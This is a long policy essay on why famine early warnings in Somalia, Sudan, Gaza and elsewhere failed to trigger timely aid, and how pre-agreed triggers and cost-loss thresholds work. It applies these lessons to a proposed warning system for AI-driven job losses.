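Margaret Buchanan-Smith and Susanna Davies had described the same failure in *The Missing Link* in 1995. They argued that most famines and food crises triggered by drought in Africa were no longer hard to predict, but that the warnings were not linked to a timely response. They had followed the droughts of 1990–91 in five countries and found that whether anyone used the warnings depended mostly on institutions and politics.

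In Chad, food aid arrived 12 months after it was recommended, at the same time as a bumper harvest. Mali and the Turkana district of Kenya did better because officials there had already planned their responses and did not have to wait for shipments from abroad. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues noticed that officials used information as an "escape-hatch". When a decision was politically awkward, they could always say they needed to know more about who was at risk and why. This is a reason to be suspicious when officials respond to a warning by asking for a better forecast.

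Politics can also speed up aid. When drought hit southern Africa in 1992–93, donors acted in time, partly because they wanted to protect economic reforms and avoid unrest. The effect of politics is even clearer in Ethiopia, where donors responded slowly to a food crisis in 2000, during the country's war with Eritrea, and much faster to one in 2003, when it had become an important ally in the US "war on terror". Better forecasts are unlikely to explain that change.

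### Why donors waited

Bailey, a researcher at Chatham House, drew on interviews with 30 donor officials, aid workers and forecasters. They described strong incentives to wait. Officials who spent money on a crisis that never came would be easy to identify and might lose their careers, while those who waited faced no comparable penalty and could share the blame with every other donor. One aid worker said of asking for early funding, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line."

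Donors therefore wanted firm evidence, and they trusted data on deaths and malnutrition most. One donor said FEWS NET's February warning was "not useful to unlock resources". But deaths and malnutrition rise steeply only once families have run out of ways to cope, so anyone who waits for that rise will respond late.

This caution was probably expensive as well as deadly. Bailey cites estimates for two nearby areas that compare the cost of acting early with that of a single emergency response:

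| Area | Early action | Emergency response | Chance of a crisis at which early action breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wajir, Kenya | $85 million | $257 million | 33% |
| Southern Ethiopia | $209 million | $1,614 million | 13% |

The last column is the first cost divided by the second. In southern Ethiopia, a donor who acted on every warning would save money even if six out of seven were false alarms. This assumes that early action makes the emergency response unnecessary. If early action did so only half the time, the break-even chances would double, to 66% and 26%. However, the calculation leaves out the value of the lives saved. A system for AI job losses would need the same comparison for each of its responses, and few governments know what it costs to help displaced workers early rather than late.

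### Nobody had to act

In aid agencies, staff in the region read the warnings, but headquarters usually decided what to do. Some agencies had no clear procedure for making or recording the decision, so nobody could later tell who had failed to act. Staff would forward a warning by email and feel that they had done their part. Staff at one agency were slow to raise the alarm because they feared an emergency would put them over budget and did not know that the agency had a way to cover the cost.

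The World Food Programme (WFP) was formally responsible for food aid in Somalia as the "provider of last resort". It kept that role even though it had pulled out of the south in January 2010, after repeated attacks on its staff and before a UN report alleged large-scale diversion of its food. Chatham House found that the group of agencies WFP led did not meet in the last five months of 2010, met twice in early 2011, and did not meet again until just before the famine declaration. Agencies also argued for months over whether to hand out cash instead of food, and they started cash programmes only after the declaration ended the debate.

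No level of warning committed anyone to a particular action. Hillier and Dempsey write that the aid system became fully operational only at IPC Phase 4, when it was too late to protect many people's livelihoods. They wanted agencies to agree on triggers, first for publicity, then for livelihood support, then for food aid. They did not expect the triggers to make the response automatic, but they would have made a failure to respond easier to see.

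Malnutrition above 15% was supposed to set off an emergency response, and southern Somalia had already passed that level in August 2010. But this threshold, the only one in place, was no longer a useful warning because many areas were always above it. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year", and Hillbruner, quoted in The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia*, called this the "normalization of crisis". The rise from 16% to 25% in five months was a much better signal than the level itself. Triggers for job losses should also be based on changes from normal levels, since some occupations have high turnover even in good years.

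### Counter-terrorism rules and access

Al Shabaab, an Islamist armed group at war with the government that Western donors supported, controlled the famine areas. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies ended up with the group. Aid to the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States cut its share. Al Shabaab also banned WFP and expelled 16 other UN agencies and aid groups.

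Chatham House acknowledges that some analysts think the famine may have been unavoidable for this reason, even with earlier funding. But by January 2012, Oxfam had reached 1.5 million people in Somalia and Save the Children more than 280,000. The United States had partly relaxed its restrictions after the declaration, so we can't tell from these figures how much agencies could have done under the earlier rules.

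The same drought hit Kenya and Ethiopia, which also had accurate warnings, but al Shabaab did not control the affected areas there. Preventive aid still came late, according to an evaluation that Hillier and Dempsey cite, yet deaths did not reach catastrophic levels except among refugees. This suggests that donors would have been slow in Somalia even without the counter-terrorism rules. War, the rules and the lack of access help explain why the delay was so much deadlier in Somalia.

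### The droughts of 2016–17 and 2022

In early 2012, with the failure in Somalia still fresh, donors responded quickly to warnings of a food crisis in the Sahel. One aid worker described the early support for Niger as "almost a blank cheque". But FEWS NET did not expect the Sahel to get worse than Phase 3, while parts of the Horn of Africa were still in Phase 4 and getting less attention. Donors had learned to act early, but embarrassment about Somalia seems to have influenced them at least as much as the forecasts.

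When severe drought returned to Somalia in 2016–17, many donors took a "no regrets" approach, increasing aid without waiting for a famine declaration and leaving more decisions to staff in the region. No famine followed. Donors were more willing to act than in 2011, but agencies also had better access, since al Shabaab had lost the capital, Mogadishu, and much other territory. Because both changes happened together, it is hard to know which mattered more.

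The drought that peaked in 2022 is weaker evidence that donors had learned. Little of the money went to early action in 2021, although Somalia already had a scheme for releasing aid based on forecasts. *Dangerous Delay 2*, by Oxfam and Save the Children, said the world was "once again responding too late and with too little". The IPC projected famine in parts of the southwest for late 2022 but never declared one. Much of the aid came too late to protect people's herds and savings, but unlike in 2011, large sums arrived without a famine declaration.

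### Proving that aid prevented a famine

When no famine follows a warning, aid may have worked, the forecasters may have exaggerated, or the rains or food prices may have turned out better than expected. Bailey says this uncertainty is one reason officials see little reward in acting early. It also lets them claim successes they may not have had. Between September and November 2001, as the United States went to war in Afghanistan, the estimated number of Afghans affected by a food crisis rose from 3.5 million to 9 million. Food aid increased and the head of USAID announced that famine had been averted, but it remains unclear whether famine had ever been likely.

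Bailey wants forecasters to publish how many people they expect to fall ill or die if no aid comes, so that donors can compare the forecast with what happens. This would help, but if fewer people died than forecast, donors could not tell whether the aid had worked or the forecast had been exaggerated. A better test would compare districts that received aid with similar districts that did not. In Somalia such districts are hard to find, because agencies try to go where hunger is worst, and the places where armed groups keep them out differ in other ways too.

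When a predicted famine does not happen, forecasters can in some cases explain why if they stated in advance what would have to happen for it to occur. In September 2026, the IPC reported a risk of famine among displaced people in Baidoa, in southwest Somalia, if El Niño brought more severe flooding and drove more people from their homes. Reuters' *Thousands of displaced in southwest Somalia could be in famine by year-end* (2026) added the condition that aid remained insufficient. By November the severe floods had not come, and the IPC lifted the famine warning, though it kept the displaced people in Phase 4 through December. The IPC could explain why the danger had passed without crediting aid or admitting a forecasting error. A warning about AI job losses could likewise state, for example, how many large employers would have to replace their call centres with AI within a year for the predicted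 losses to occur.

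## Gaza, Sudan and the shutdown of FEWS NET

In 2011 forecasters were free to publish their warnings about Somalia, and the failure came afterwards. In Sudan and Gaza, governments interfered with the warnings. Governments can interfere with the IPC's warnings because it collects no data of its own and a government official usually leads its working group in each country. Nicholas Haan, who devised the system while working on aid to Somalia, found that involving local leaders made them more willing to accept hard decisions about where to send aid. But a government at war may prefer that nobody finds a famine. *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It’s failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) quotes Jeremy Konyndyk, a former head of US disaster relief, as saying that the arrangement "gives a veto to any belligerent party" that does not want a famine declared.

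### Sudan: six months to confirm a famine

Civil war broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army-backed government and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces. In January 2024, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) measured the upper arms of 659 randomly chosen children in Zamzam, a camp in North Darfur that sheltered about 500,000 people, and found almost 25% acutely malnourished. The IPC's famine threshold for acute malnutrition is usually 30%, based on children's weight and height, but it is 15% for arm measurements because this method tends to identify fewer children. MSF published its results in February, but the IPC did not confirm famine in Zamzam until August.

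Masri and colleagues found that the government had tried to invalidate the survey. The head of North Darfur's health ministry said aid groups exaggerated hunger to raise money. The government also had a military reason to object, because a famine finding would have increased pressure to open a border crossing from Chad. Sudan's ambassador to the UN called the crossing a "Pandora's box" because arms might reach the RSF through it. When the agriculture minister raised similar concerns, Jose Lopez, the IPC's programme manager, replied that a famine review could not take them into account.

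It is unclear how many people died in the meantime. MSF estimated in February that a child was dying in the camp every two hours, or 12 a day. Satellite images of seven graveyards showed at least 1.6 new graves a day in March and at least 4 a day by November. The images miss some graves, especially children's, but the two estimates are too far apart to give a confident figure. The images do show that the daily number of new graves rose during the six months before the IPC confirmed the famine.

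On 22 November 2024, the IPC announced a new rule for when something exceptional, such as officials stalling or interfering, obstructs a government-led analysis. The IPC's own experts must take over the analysis within two weeks of the first signs of famine. The Famine Review Committee's check would typically add two to three weeks, so under this rule the IPC might have confirmed the famine in Zamzam about five weeks after MSF published its survey.

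Sudan's government temporarily halted its IPC analysis in October, according to a document reported by RTÉ. On 23 December it suspended its participation in the IPC (Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues, 2024, *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*). The IPC still published its findings the next day. It reported famine in at least five areas, projected famine in five more by May 2025 and found a risk of famine in another 17, according to its summary on ReliefWeb, a UN information service.

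The agriculture minister objected that the analysis lacked recent malnutrition data, ignored a successful growing season and relied on doubtful data from areas held by the RSF. The government also said the IPC should have consulted its team before publishing, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024). The complaint about missing data was partly fair because fighting had disrupted surveys on both sides. But the government had itself obstructed the IPC's work, and a good harvest elsewhere did not help people in a camp that supplies could not reach.

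Publishing without a government's consent can provoke retaliation. In 2021, the IPC found more than 350,000 people in Phase 5 conditions in Ethiopia's Tigray region and published the analysis with a note that the government had not endorsed it. The government later expelled seven senior UN officials and stopped working with the IPC, which had carried out no further analyses in Ethiopia by December 2024. Risking such a response may be justified to report a famine, but probably not to settle a disagreement over Phase 3, so the November rule sensibly applies only when famine is in question.

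Authorities can also exaggerate hunger. In Yemen in 2023, Houthi rebels chose the people who collected survey data and then pressed the IPC to classify many urban areas as emergencies, according to sources who spoke to Masri and colleagues. An IPC team concluded that the data overstated hunger. The IPC did not publish the Houthi analysis, and it withheld its own for security reasons. The Houthis deny applying any pressure.

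The 2024 rule also cannot make up for missing surveys. In November 2025, the IPC's *Sudan* (2025) analysis reported famine in El Fasher and the besieged town of Kadugli. It estimated that conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, were similar to Kadugli's, but left Dilling unclassified for lack of data. An army that keeps survey teams out of a town can therefore prevent the IPC from classifying a famine there. FEWS NET's *Sudan Food Security Outlook* (2025) handled the same gap better by calling famine in Dilling "possible" and stating that direct evidence was limited.

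Surveys have since resumed in much of Darfur. In May 2026, WFP, FAO and UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) put 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in five, in Phase 3 or worse. An IPC alert in October reported worsening malnutrition and a severe drought across more than half the country. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that surveys in two South Darfur camps found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished.

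### The withdrawn warning for north Gaza

FEWS NET can report on a government without its consent, but it depends on the government that funds it. In late 2024, it warned repeatedly about north Gaza, where an Israeli military operation had cut off most food since early October. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024) estimated that 75,000 to 95,000 people were still there in early November. In December, FEWS NET warned in a new report that famine was imminent.

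Jacob Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the data "outdated and inaccurate". The report assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained. Lew put the number at 7,000 to 15,000, according to The Palestine Chronicle (2024). The difference matters because food for 5,000 people would meet 7% of the needs of 70,000 people but half the needs of 10,000. FEWS NET said its finding would hold even if only 10,000 people remained, which covers all of Lew's range except 7,000 to 10,000.

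FEWS NET then took the report down. US officials confirmed that they had asked it to, according to AP's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (2024). USAID told AP that it had pointed out discrepancies in the population figures before publication and that FEWS NET had published the report without resolving them.

It was reasonable for the funder to question this population estimate. But FEWS NET could have left the report online, with Lew's figures next to its own, and shown what each implied, much as the IPC had printed Ethiopia's disagreement. Withdrawing the report left aid agencies with no assessment to use and gave other governments reason to think that pressure works.

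### The famine finding of August 2025

In Gaza the IPC had no local working group when the war began, so it set one up under its own staff. It feared for the safety of analysts who worked there, so they joined video calls with their cameras off and used numbers instead of names.

In early August 2025, the analysts put Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, in at least Phase 4. They could not reach a conclusion on deaths or agree on a classification, and the case went to the Famine Review Committee. On 22 August, the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) classified the governorate in famine "with reasonable evidence" and projected that it would spread to two more governorates by the end of September. The committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar or worse but did not classify the area because it had too little evidence. Reuters (2025) reported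 that the finding meant 514,000 people were in famine and that, five days later, Israel asked the IPC to retract it.

In September, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli body that oversees aid to Gaza, set out Israel's objections at length in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). The IPC Famine Review Committee answered some of those objections in December, in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025).

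**The malnutrition threshold.** Bombing had destroyed much of the equipment for weighing children in Gaza and measuring their height, so health workers measured their arms instead. The committee therefore used the 15% threshold for arm measurements. It defended this with nine surveys from the Middle East, in which the malnutrition rate by weight and height was typically 1.9 times the rate by arm measurement. At that ratio, the usual 30% threshold corresponds to about 16% by arm measurement (30 ÷ 1.9). Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same dataset, which gives about 23%. An arm-measurement rate of 18% would be at famine level by the committee's calculation but well below it by Israel's.

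Some critics said the IPC had lowered its standard for Gaza, which the IPC told The JC was "completely false". The record supports the IPC. It had used 15% in every Gaza review since March 2024, and four of the five reviews did not put malnutrition in Phase 5. But this does not settle whether 15% is the right figure for Gaza. The committee acknowledged that other ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results, and publishing those results would have strengthened its case.

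Israel pointed out that the tables in the committee's report covered about 7,500 children and did not match its charts. A fuller dataset for July, with more than 15,700 children, put malnutrition at 12.2%, below both thresholds. By Israel's account, the IPC then acknowledged that it had used a later dataset not included in the report. Israel alleges that this dataset contained samples that should have been excluded, simple averages presented as age-weighted, and dates altered in a way that exaggerated the rise.

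The committee replied that aid groups update the database almost daily, so copies from different days differ slightly, but not enough to change the results significantly. The reply explains why two datasets existed, but it does not address the specific charges about averages and dates. Publishing the exact data with the finding would have let outsiders check them.

Many of the children screened for malnutrition in Gaza came from clinics and feeding programmes, which Israel says makes them unrepresentative. The committee agreed that such data can be biased, but in either direction. Parents may be more likely to bring in a sick child, which would overstate malnutrition. But the screenings usually skipped children already in treatment, and many of those screened were getting extra food, which would understate it. On balance, the committee thought the data understated malnutrition. Aid groups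 had planned a proper household survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. Alex de Waal, a famine expert, told the BBC that Israel prevents aid groups from collecting data and then "complains about the quality of the data".

Israel argues that a famine in Gaza City would have killed 100 to 200 people a day through malnutrition, and that even the Gaza health ministry's figures were far lower. The famine finding was made only "with reasonable evidence", so it did not need direct evidence that deaths had passed the famine threshold. In its letter to the IPC, quoted by Israel National News, Israel said the committee had inferred more than thirty times as many deaths as were reported. War makes deaths hard to count, so the true number was probably higher than the recorded one. But inferring a gap that large relies heavily on judgement, and the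 deaths are the least certain part of the finding.

Israel also complained that the IPC had not consulted it, that the committee had stressed the worse of two conflicting food surveys, and that some committee members had publicly supported attacks on Israel. The December statement reaffirms the famine finding but does not address these complaints.

By then, no part of Gaza was in famine. FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025) attributed this to the October ceasefire and better access for aid and trade. The committee described a cycle in which Israel restricted supplies, hunger rose, the IPC issued an alert, and supplies then generally increased. If the alerts helped bring about those increases, they achieved more than the early warnings for Somalia did in 2011.

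### FEWS NET goes dark

In January 2025, the new Trump administration froze foreign aid and began dismantling USAID, and FEWS NET shut down. The freeze covered nearly all foreign aid, which is enough to explain the shutdown without the dispute over north Gaza. FEWS NET's contract had cost about $64 million in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). That was about 0.4% of the $15 billion a year that Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, said the United States was spending on humanitarian aid.

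FEWS NET's website also went offline, along with the maps and data that aid groups had relied on to decide where to store food and when to send it. In 2024, its reports had helped USAID choose which towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should receive food by airdrop. The IPC lost one of its partners and could not easily fill the gap, since it had only 60 paid staff and an annual budget of $8.5 million, less than a seventh of FEWS NET's. Other programmes that collected humanitarian data were also disrupted or dismantled, according to the Feinstein International Center's *What the FEWS NET closure means for famine prevention*.

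The closure also removed a second opinion on the IPC's assessments. After it reopened, FEWS NET (2025) said famine was possible in North Gaza, which the IPC had left unclassified. The IPC later left Dilling unclassified too.

FEWS NET came back after about six months. Devex reported that its contractors were gradually restarting work and that the State Department would take over its management. Emanuel (2025), in *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom*, questioned whether it would be as effective as before and whether it would be politicized.

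By August 2026, FEWS NET had stopped updating its reports on Somalia and had left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular outlook on where people would need food aid, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). When Konyndyk looked up Somalia on FEWS NET's map that month, he found only a grey outline. The United States had cut aid to all three countries. In January it had frozen nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia after accusing officials there of seizing food. Konyndyk thinks the administration did not want its own system to document the results of the cuts. The State Department said FEWS NET's coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities".

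After former USAID staff and several organizations protested, the department told NPR on 31 August that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. FEWS NET had still published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the previous autumn, so its return has been only partial. A country can disappear from FEWS NET's reports without any change in how hungry people are. The IPC continued to cover Somalia and warned of possible famine in Baidoa that September.

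### Protecting a job-loss warning from the same pressures

The trackers for AI job losses have similar weak points. Anthropic funds its own tracker and also sells the technology whose effects are being tracked. California's tracker depends on the state's claims records. Official statistics are also vulnerable to pressure, since President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

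A warning system should therefore have several funders, so that it can keep running if any one of them leaves. If four funders each pay a quarter, the system would lose only a quarter of its budget when one left. Having several funders helps less if every tracker relies on the same surveys, because all the trackers would fail if those surveys stopped. The Center for Global Development has urged Congress to fully fund the surveys behind famine warnings, and the household surveys and claims records behind job-loss warnings need full funding too.

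The system should also publish on fixed dates. Governments and companies could see a draft and correct errors by a deadline, but they could not delay or withdraw a report. The system would print any remaining objections next to its findings. A fixed schedule makes an omission obvious, as Somalia's grey outline was. Publishing the data with each grade would prevent many arguments like the one that followed the Gaza finding.

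The system should set its rules for missing data before anyone has an interest in the answer. Suppose ten call-centre companies of equal size are required to report their staff numbers. Six report cuts of 20% and four refuse to answer. Total employment has fallen by 12% if the four cut nobody, and by 20% if they made the same cuts as the others. The system should publish both figures and explain the gap, so that companies cannot make the losses look smaller by staying silent. Where it cannot assign a definite grade, it should give the least severe grade that the evidence supports and state that the true one may be worse.

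Finally, a named body needs the power to issue a grade without the government's consent. The IPC's 2024 rule is a good model, but it applies only once evidence points to famine, and a government can keep that evidence from appearing by blocking surveys. For job losses, a missed deadline should be enough for the body to take over, whatever the reason. Its members should disclose any money they receive from AI companies, unions or governments. They would also need to check for exaggeration, as the IPC did in Yemen, because a state that stands to gain federal aid from a higher grade has a reason to overstate its losses.

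## Aid agreed in advance: Bangladesh, Somalia and Malawi

Most of the delay in Somalia in 2011 came after the forecasts, while donors and agencies decided whether to act, what to do and who would pay. Under anticipatory action, agencies settle these questions beforehand. They choose a forecast, set a trigger level, write down what each of them will do when the forecast crosses it, and set money aside. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) provided about half of the world's pre-arranged money for this purpose in 2024, and it also requires a study of each scheme's results (CERF, 2025).

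The method can be very fast. On 24 October 2025, forecasts for Hurricane Melissa crossed the trigger for Cuba. The UN activated its plan within four minutes, releasing $4 million for food, tents, water tanks and other supplies. The hurricane made landfall five days later. Between 2020 and November 2025, CERF paid out $147 million through such schemes in 15 countries.

### Bangladesh: cash before the flood peak

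In July 2020, the World Food Programme (WFP) used forecasts for one gauging station on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh to decide when to send cash to poor households nearby. The plan had two triggers. First, WFP would get ready if the forecast showed a better-than-even chance of the river reaching a flow expected only once in five years. This happened on 4 July, and WFP began phoning households to check their details. Second, WFP would send the cash if the forecast water level reached 85 centimetres above the government's danger level, which it did on 11 July.

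WFP made more than half of the payments on 14 July. On average, the money arrived seven days before the water peaked in the recipients' area. Each of the 23,434 households got 4,500 taka, worth $53 according to Anticipation Hub, a website where aid groups share lessons about acting early. That would buy about two weeks' food. In 2019, similar aid arrived 100 days after the flood peak.

WFP could not run a randomized trial in an emergency. It had time to sign up only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it left out households that were on the same lists of poor families as the recipients but had no working bKash account. In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) instead used these households as a comparison group, surveying 2,235 of them and 6,803 households that WFP had selected for the cash. The second column below is the comparison group's average plus the estimated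 effect of the cash.

| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any step to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction about three months later, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

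Most of these effects are small, as one would expect from two weeks' food money in a flood that lasted more than a month. The largest effect, on going without food, is less reliable because people had to recall it five months later. Recipients also had slightly more schooling than the other group, and the researchers had no data on income or assets before the flood. But the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction were similar among people with no schooling.

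The study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that money sent before a flood does more good than the same money sent a week later. An earlier version, Pople, Hill and colleagues' *The importance of being early*, reported in its abstract that acting even one day earlier near the peak improved people's welfare. The 2026 version calls this result exploratory because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The better evidence for acting early is that recipients moved more people and animals out of danger, which later payments could not have helped them do.

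The cash may also have worked partly as a warning. Only 60% of the comparison group said they had received any early warning of the flood, and a sudden payment from WFP might have alerted people to the danger. The study cannot separate this effect from that of the money itself. If the warning mattered most, text messages might achieve much of the benefit at a much lower cost.

### Somalia: money tied to hunger forecasts

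Droughts develop slowly and have no obvious peak. For Somalia, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, therefore tied CERF's money to forecasts of hunger on the IPC scale. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* sets two conditions, which both have to hold:

- forecasters project more than 20% of the population in Phase 3 or worse
- they also project either a further 5% increase in that group or more than 2.5% of the population in Phase 4 or worse

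The projections that count are those that FSNAU and FEWS NET provide each quarter.

In June 2020, the projected share of people in Somalia in Phase 3 or worse reached 22%, and CERF released $15 million. The plan was for drought, but the causes were locusts, floods and COVID-19. Gettliffe (2021), in *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*, found from 24 interviews that nobody had settled in advance whether drought money could go to other crises. Agencies had to rework their activities, and their capacity to carry them out seems to have limited the response more than funding did. The forecast covered July to September, but the work continued until December, so it is unclear how much of it prevented harm.

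Gettliffe recommends triggers tied to a specific disaster. That would make the plan fit the disaster better, but a drought trigger would have released no aid in 2020. It might be better to use one general trigger with a separate plan for each likely cause. A system for AI job losses would need something similar, because unemployment rises both when employers stop hiring graduates and when they dismiss experienced staff, but the two groups need different help.

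The forecasts crossed the trigger again in February 2021, this time because of an approaching drought, and CERF released $20 million. CERF recorded no further payout under the scheme, even for the drought that peaked in 2022. By November 2025, CERF supported such schemes in 20 countries, but Somalia was no longer one of them.

Other aid groups in the region rely on different projections. The Somali Red Crescent combines FEWS NET's forecasts with a rainfall index. A plan for Somaliland published by the German aid group Welthungerhilfe (2026) uses FSNAU's IPC projections, a government drought index and reports from local communities. In January 2025, the Red Crescent's plan reached its trigger just as the US aid freeze shut FEWS NET down, and the Red Crescent's partners had to work out whether IPC projections could replace FEWS NET's.

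Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* describes a comparison of FEWS NET and IPC forecasts for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. The two were about equally accurate, with FEWS NET's projections matching the later classification 62% of the time and the IPC's 65%. However, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 considerably more often, and in some districts the share of months in those phases differed by more than 10 percentage points. With a 10-point gap, a district would meet a Phase 4 trigger in 12 more months over ten years. An agency that switched from FEWS NET's projections to the IPC's but kept the same trigger would therefore make aid harder to release, perhaps without realizing it.

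### Malawi: insurance for the wrong maize

Some governments buy insurance instead of relying on a fund. In 2015, Malawi paid $4.7 million for a year's drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose insurance arm sells policies to governments. The agency's computer model uses satellite data on rainfall to estimate whether a country's main crop got enough water. If there is a shortfall, the model estimates how many people are affected, and then the cost of helping them. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi would be paid up to $30 million if the model's estimates were above 1.39 million people and $58.58 million.

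A severe drought followed, and Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government, UN agencies and aid groups estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated that the drought affected 20,594 people, so the policy paid nothing. It also placed them in the centre of the country, although field studies found that the south was worst affected.

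African Risk Capacity (2016) investigated the model's estimate with researchers from Malawi, who surveyed farming households. The model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many had switched to 90-day varieties. These have less time than slower maize to recover from a dry spell if rain comes later in the season, and the 2015–16 rains were especially bad for them. Correcting this one assumption raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million.

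In November, the insurer announced a payment of $8.1 million under an amended policy. Malawi received it in January 2017. The government had planned to get any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

African Risk Capacity maintained that its model had worked as designed and that the crop information was out of date. It also rejected ActionAid's findings, according to VOA. The protection Malawi had bought depended on both the model and the data. Even the corrected estimate was less than a third of the number of people who needed food, partly because the model counted only the effects of that season's drought. Food prices had also risen sharply, and floods and drought had damaged the previous year's harvest.

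### Basis risk

Basis risk is the chance that the index behind a trigger doesn't match what people on the ground experience. In Malawi, the index was wrong partly because it relied on an old assumption about crops and partly because it left out other causes of hunger. An earlier contract in Malawi used a drought index averaged over the whole country. It never paid out in four years, despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country. Basis risk can also lead to payments when nobody has been harmed, but people rarely complain about those.

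An index of AI job losses could fail in the same three ways, by relying on outdated exposure scores, missing graduates whom nobody hired, or averaging losses across the whole economy.

Reeves argues that insurers need a reserve fund to pay people whom the index misses, and a process for reviewing decisions. African Risk Capacity had no set review process in 2016, which helps explain why the dispute took months. The usual objection is that index insurance works because nobody can influence the payout. If governments could negotiate after every bad season, the insurer could not predict its costs, and buyers would have less reason to avoid risks. For this reason, the German government, one of African Risk Capacity's main backers, opposed setting a precedent. Agreeing in advance on what evidence could overrule the index, such as a household survey completed within six weeks, would answer much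 of this objection.

Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. An evaluation published by the UK's foreign ministry, FCDO, found widespread distrust of the model in Malawi and Kenya, but also found that the model's fit to each country had improved greatly over two or three years. Malawi later bought drought cover again. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024) reported that the payout arrived in August 2024, the same year the government declared a state of disaster over another drought.

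### When a warning justifies acting

Agencies still have to decide how likely a crisis must be before they act. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting avoids if the crisis comes, and p the probability of the crisis. Let T be the total loss if the crisis comes and nobody has acted. The average cost of each choice is then:

- waiting: pT
- acting: C + p(T − L)

Acting is cheaper when C + p(T − L) is less than pT. The pT on each side cancels, which leaves the cost-loss rule, C < pL, or p > C/L. The break-even chances for Wajir and southern Ethiopia in 2011 came from the same ratio, with L as the cost of a late emergency response.

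Suppose an agency is considering three steps before a possible drought. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Cost (C) | Loss avoided if the drought comes (L) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check people's phone numbers and accounts, so that cash can go out quickly | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |
| Buy and store animal feed | $600,000 | $1.5 million | 40% |
| Send cash | $1.2 million | $2 million | 60% |

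If forecasters put the chance of drought at 20%, the agency should check the accounts by phone now but hold back the cash. The phone checks cost $20,000, less than the average loss of $80,000 (0.2 × $400,000) they avoid. Sending the cash would cost $1.2 million, more than the average loss of $400,000 it would avoid.

Buying the feed at a 20% risk makes sense only because the agency can resell it, for say $450,000, if the rains come. When an agency can recover an amount R if no crisis comes, the threshold falls to (C − R)/(L − R). For the feed, that is $150,000 ÷ $1,050,000, or about 14%. Steps that are cheap or easy to reverse should therefore have much lower thresholds than expensive, permanent ones.

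Pople and colleagues also point out that if the flood never comes, the cash still benefits the poor families who receive it. If the $1.2 million in the example did $600,000 worth of good in a year without drought, the threshold would fall from 60% to about 43%. An agency with a tight budget might still prefer to wait, because it would not get the money back.

The two triggers in Bangladesh followed this logic, but the first was probably too strict. It required more than a 50% chance of an extreme flood, even though the phone calls WFP made in response were inexpensive. WFP reached 38,000 of the 40,000 households on its list but paid only 23,434. With more time, it might have signed up several mobile-money companies and paid many of the rest. Since the Jamuna floods often, WFP could do that work before every monsoon without waiting for a forecast.

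The rule needs accurate inputs. L includes only losses that the agency can prevent, so a shortage of staff to deliver the aid lowers L and raises the threshold. The rule also assumes that the agency must act now or not at all. If a better forecast is due next week and the step would still work then, waiting may be better. FEWS NET's main forecast doesn't include a probability, so donors would have to estimate p from how often similar forecasts came true. In Somalia, a projection of Phase 4 was more often followed by a milder phase than by Phase 4, so such a projection could justify storing animal feed but not the most expensive forms of aid.

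Thresholds should also differ between organizations, because their costs differ. *Rethinking Early Warning*, from Columbia University's Food for Humanity Initiative, describes a project that first asks each organization about its decisions, constraints and tolerance for risk, then sets triggers to match. A threshold that suits WFP's shipping department may be useless to a local clinic deciding whether to stock food for malnourished children. A single national alarm for AI job losses would have the same weakness, since a college adding a training course and a legislature extending benefits face very different costs.

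### Thin evidence and idle money

Evidence that anticipatory action does lasting good is limited. Five months after the flood in Bangladesh, children's meals and life satisfaction no longer differed between families that got cash and those that didn't, because the families without cash had caught up. Adults in the households that got cash did have better diets. Few other rigorous studies exist, though Pople and colleagues cite one of payments to Mongolian herders before a severe winter. CERF cites an FAO estimate that each dollar spent early returns up to seven dollars, but the typical return is unclear.

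The reply is that emergency aid should be judged mainly by what happens during the emergency. If far fewer people went a whole day without eating, $53 was well spent even if the difference later disappeared. Pople and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that short periods of hunger can harm young children for decades, but their own study did not follow children long enough to test this. The reply is less convincing when the alternative is fast aid after the disaster, which would avoid sending money to places that don't flood. Nobody has yet properly tested the two approaches against each other.

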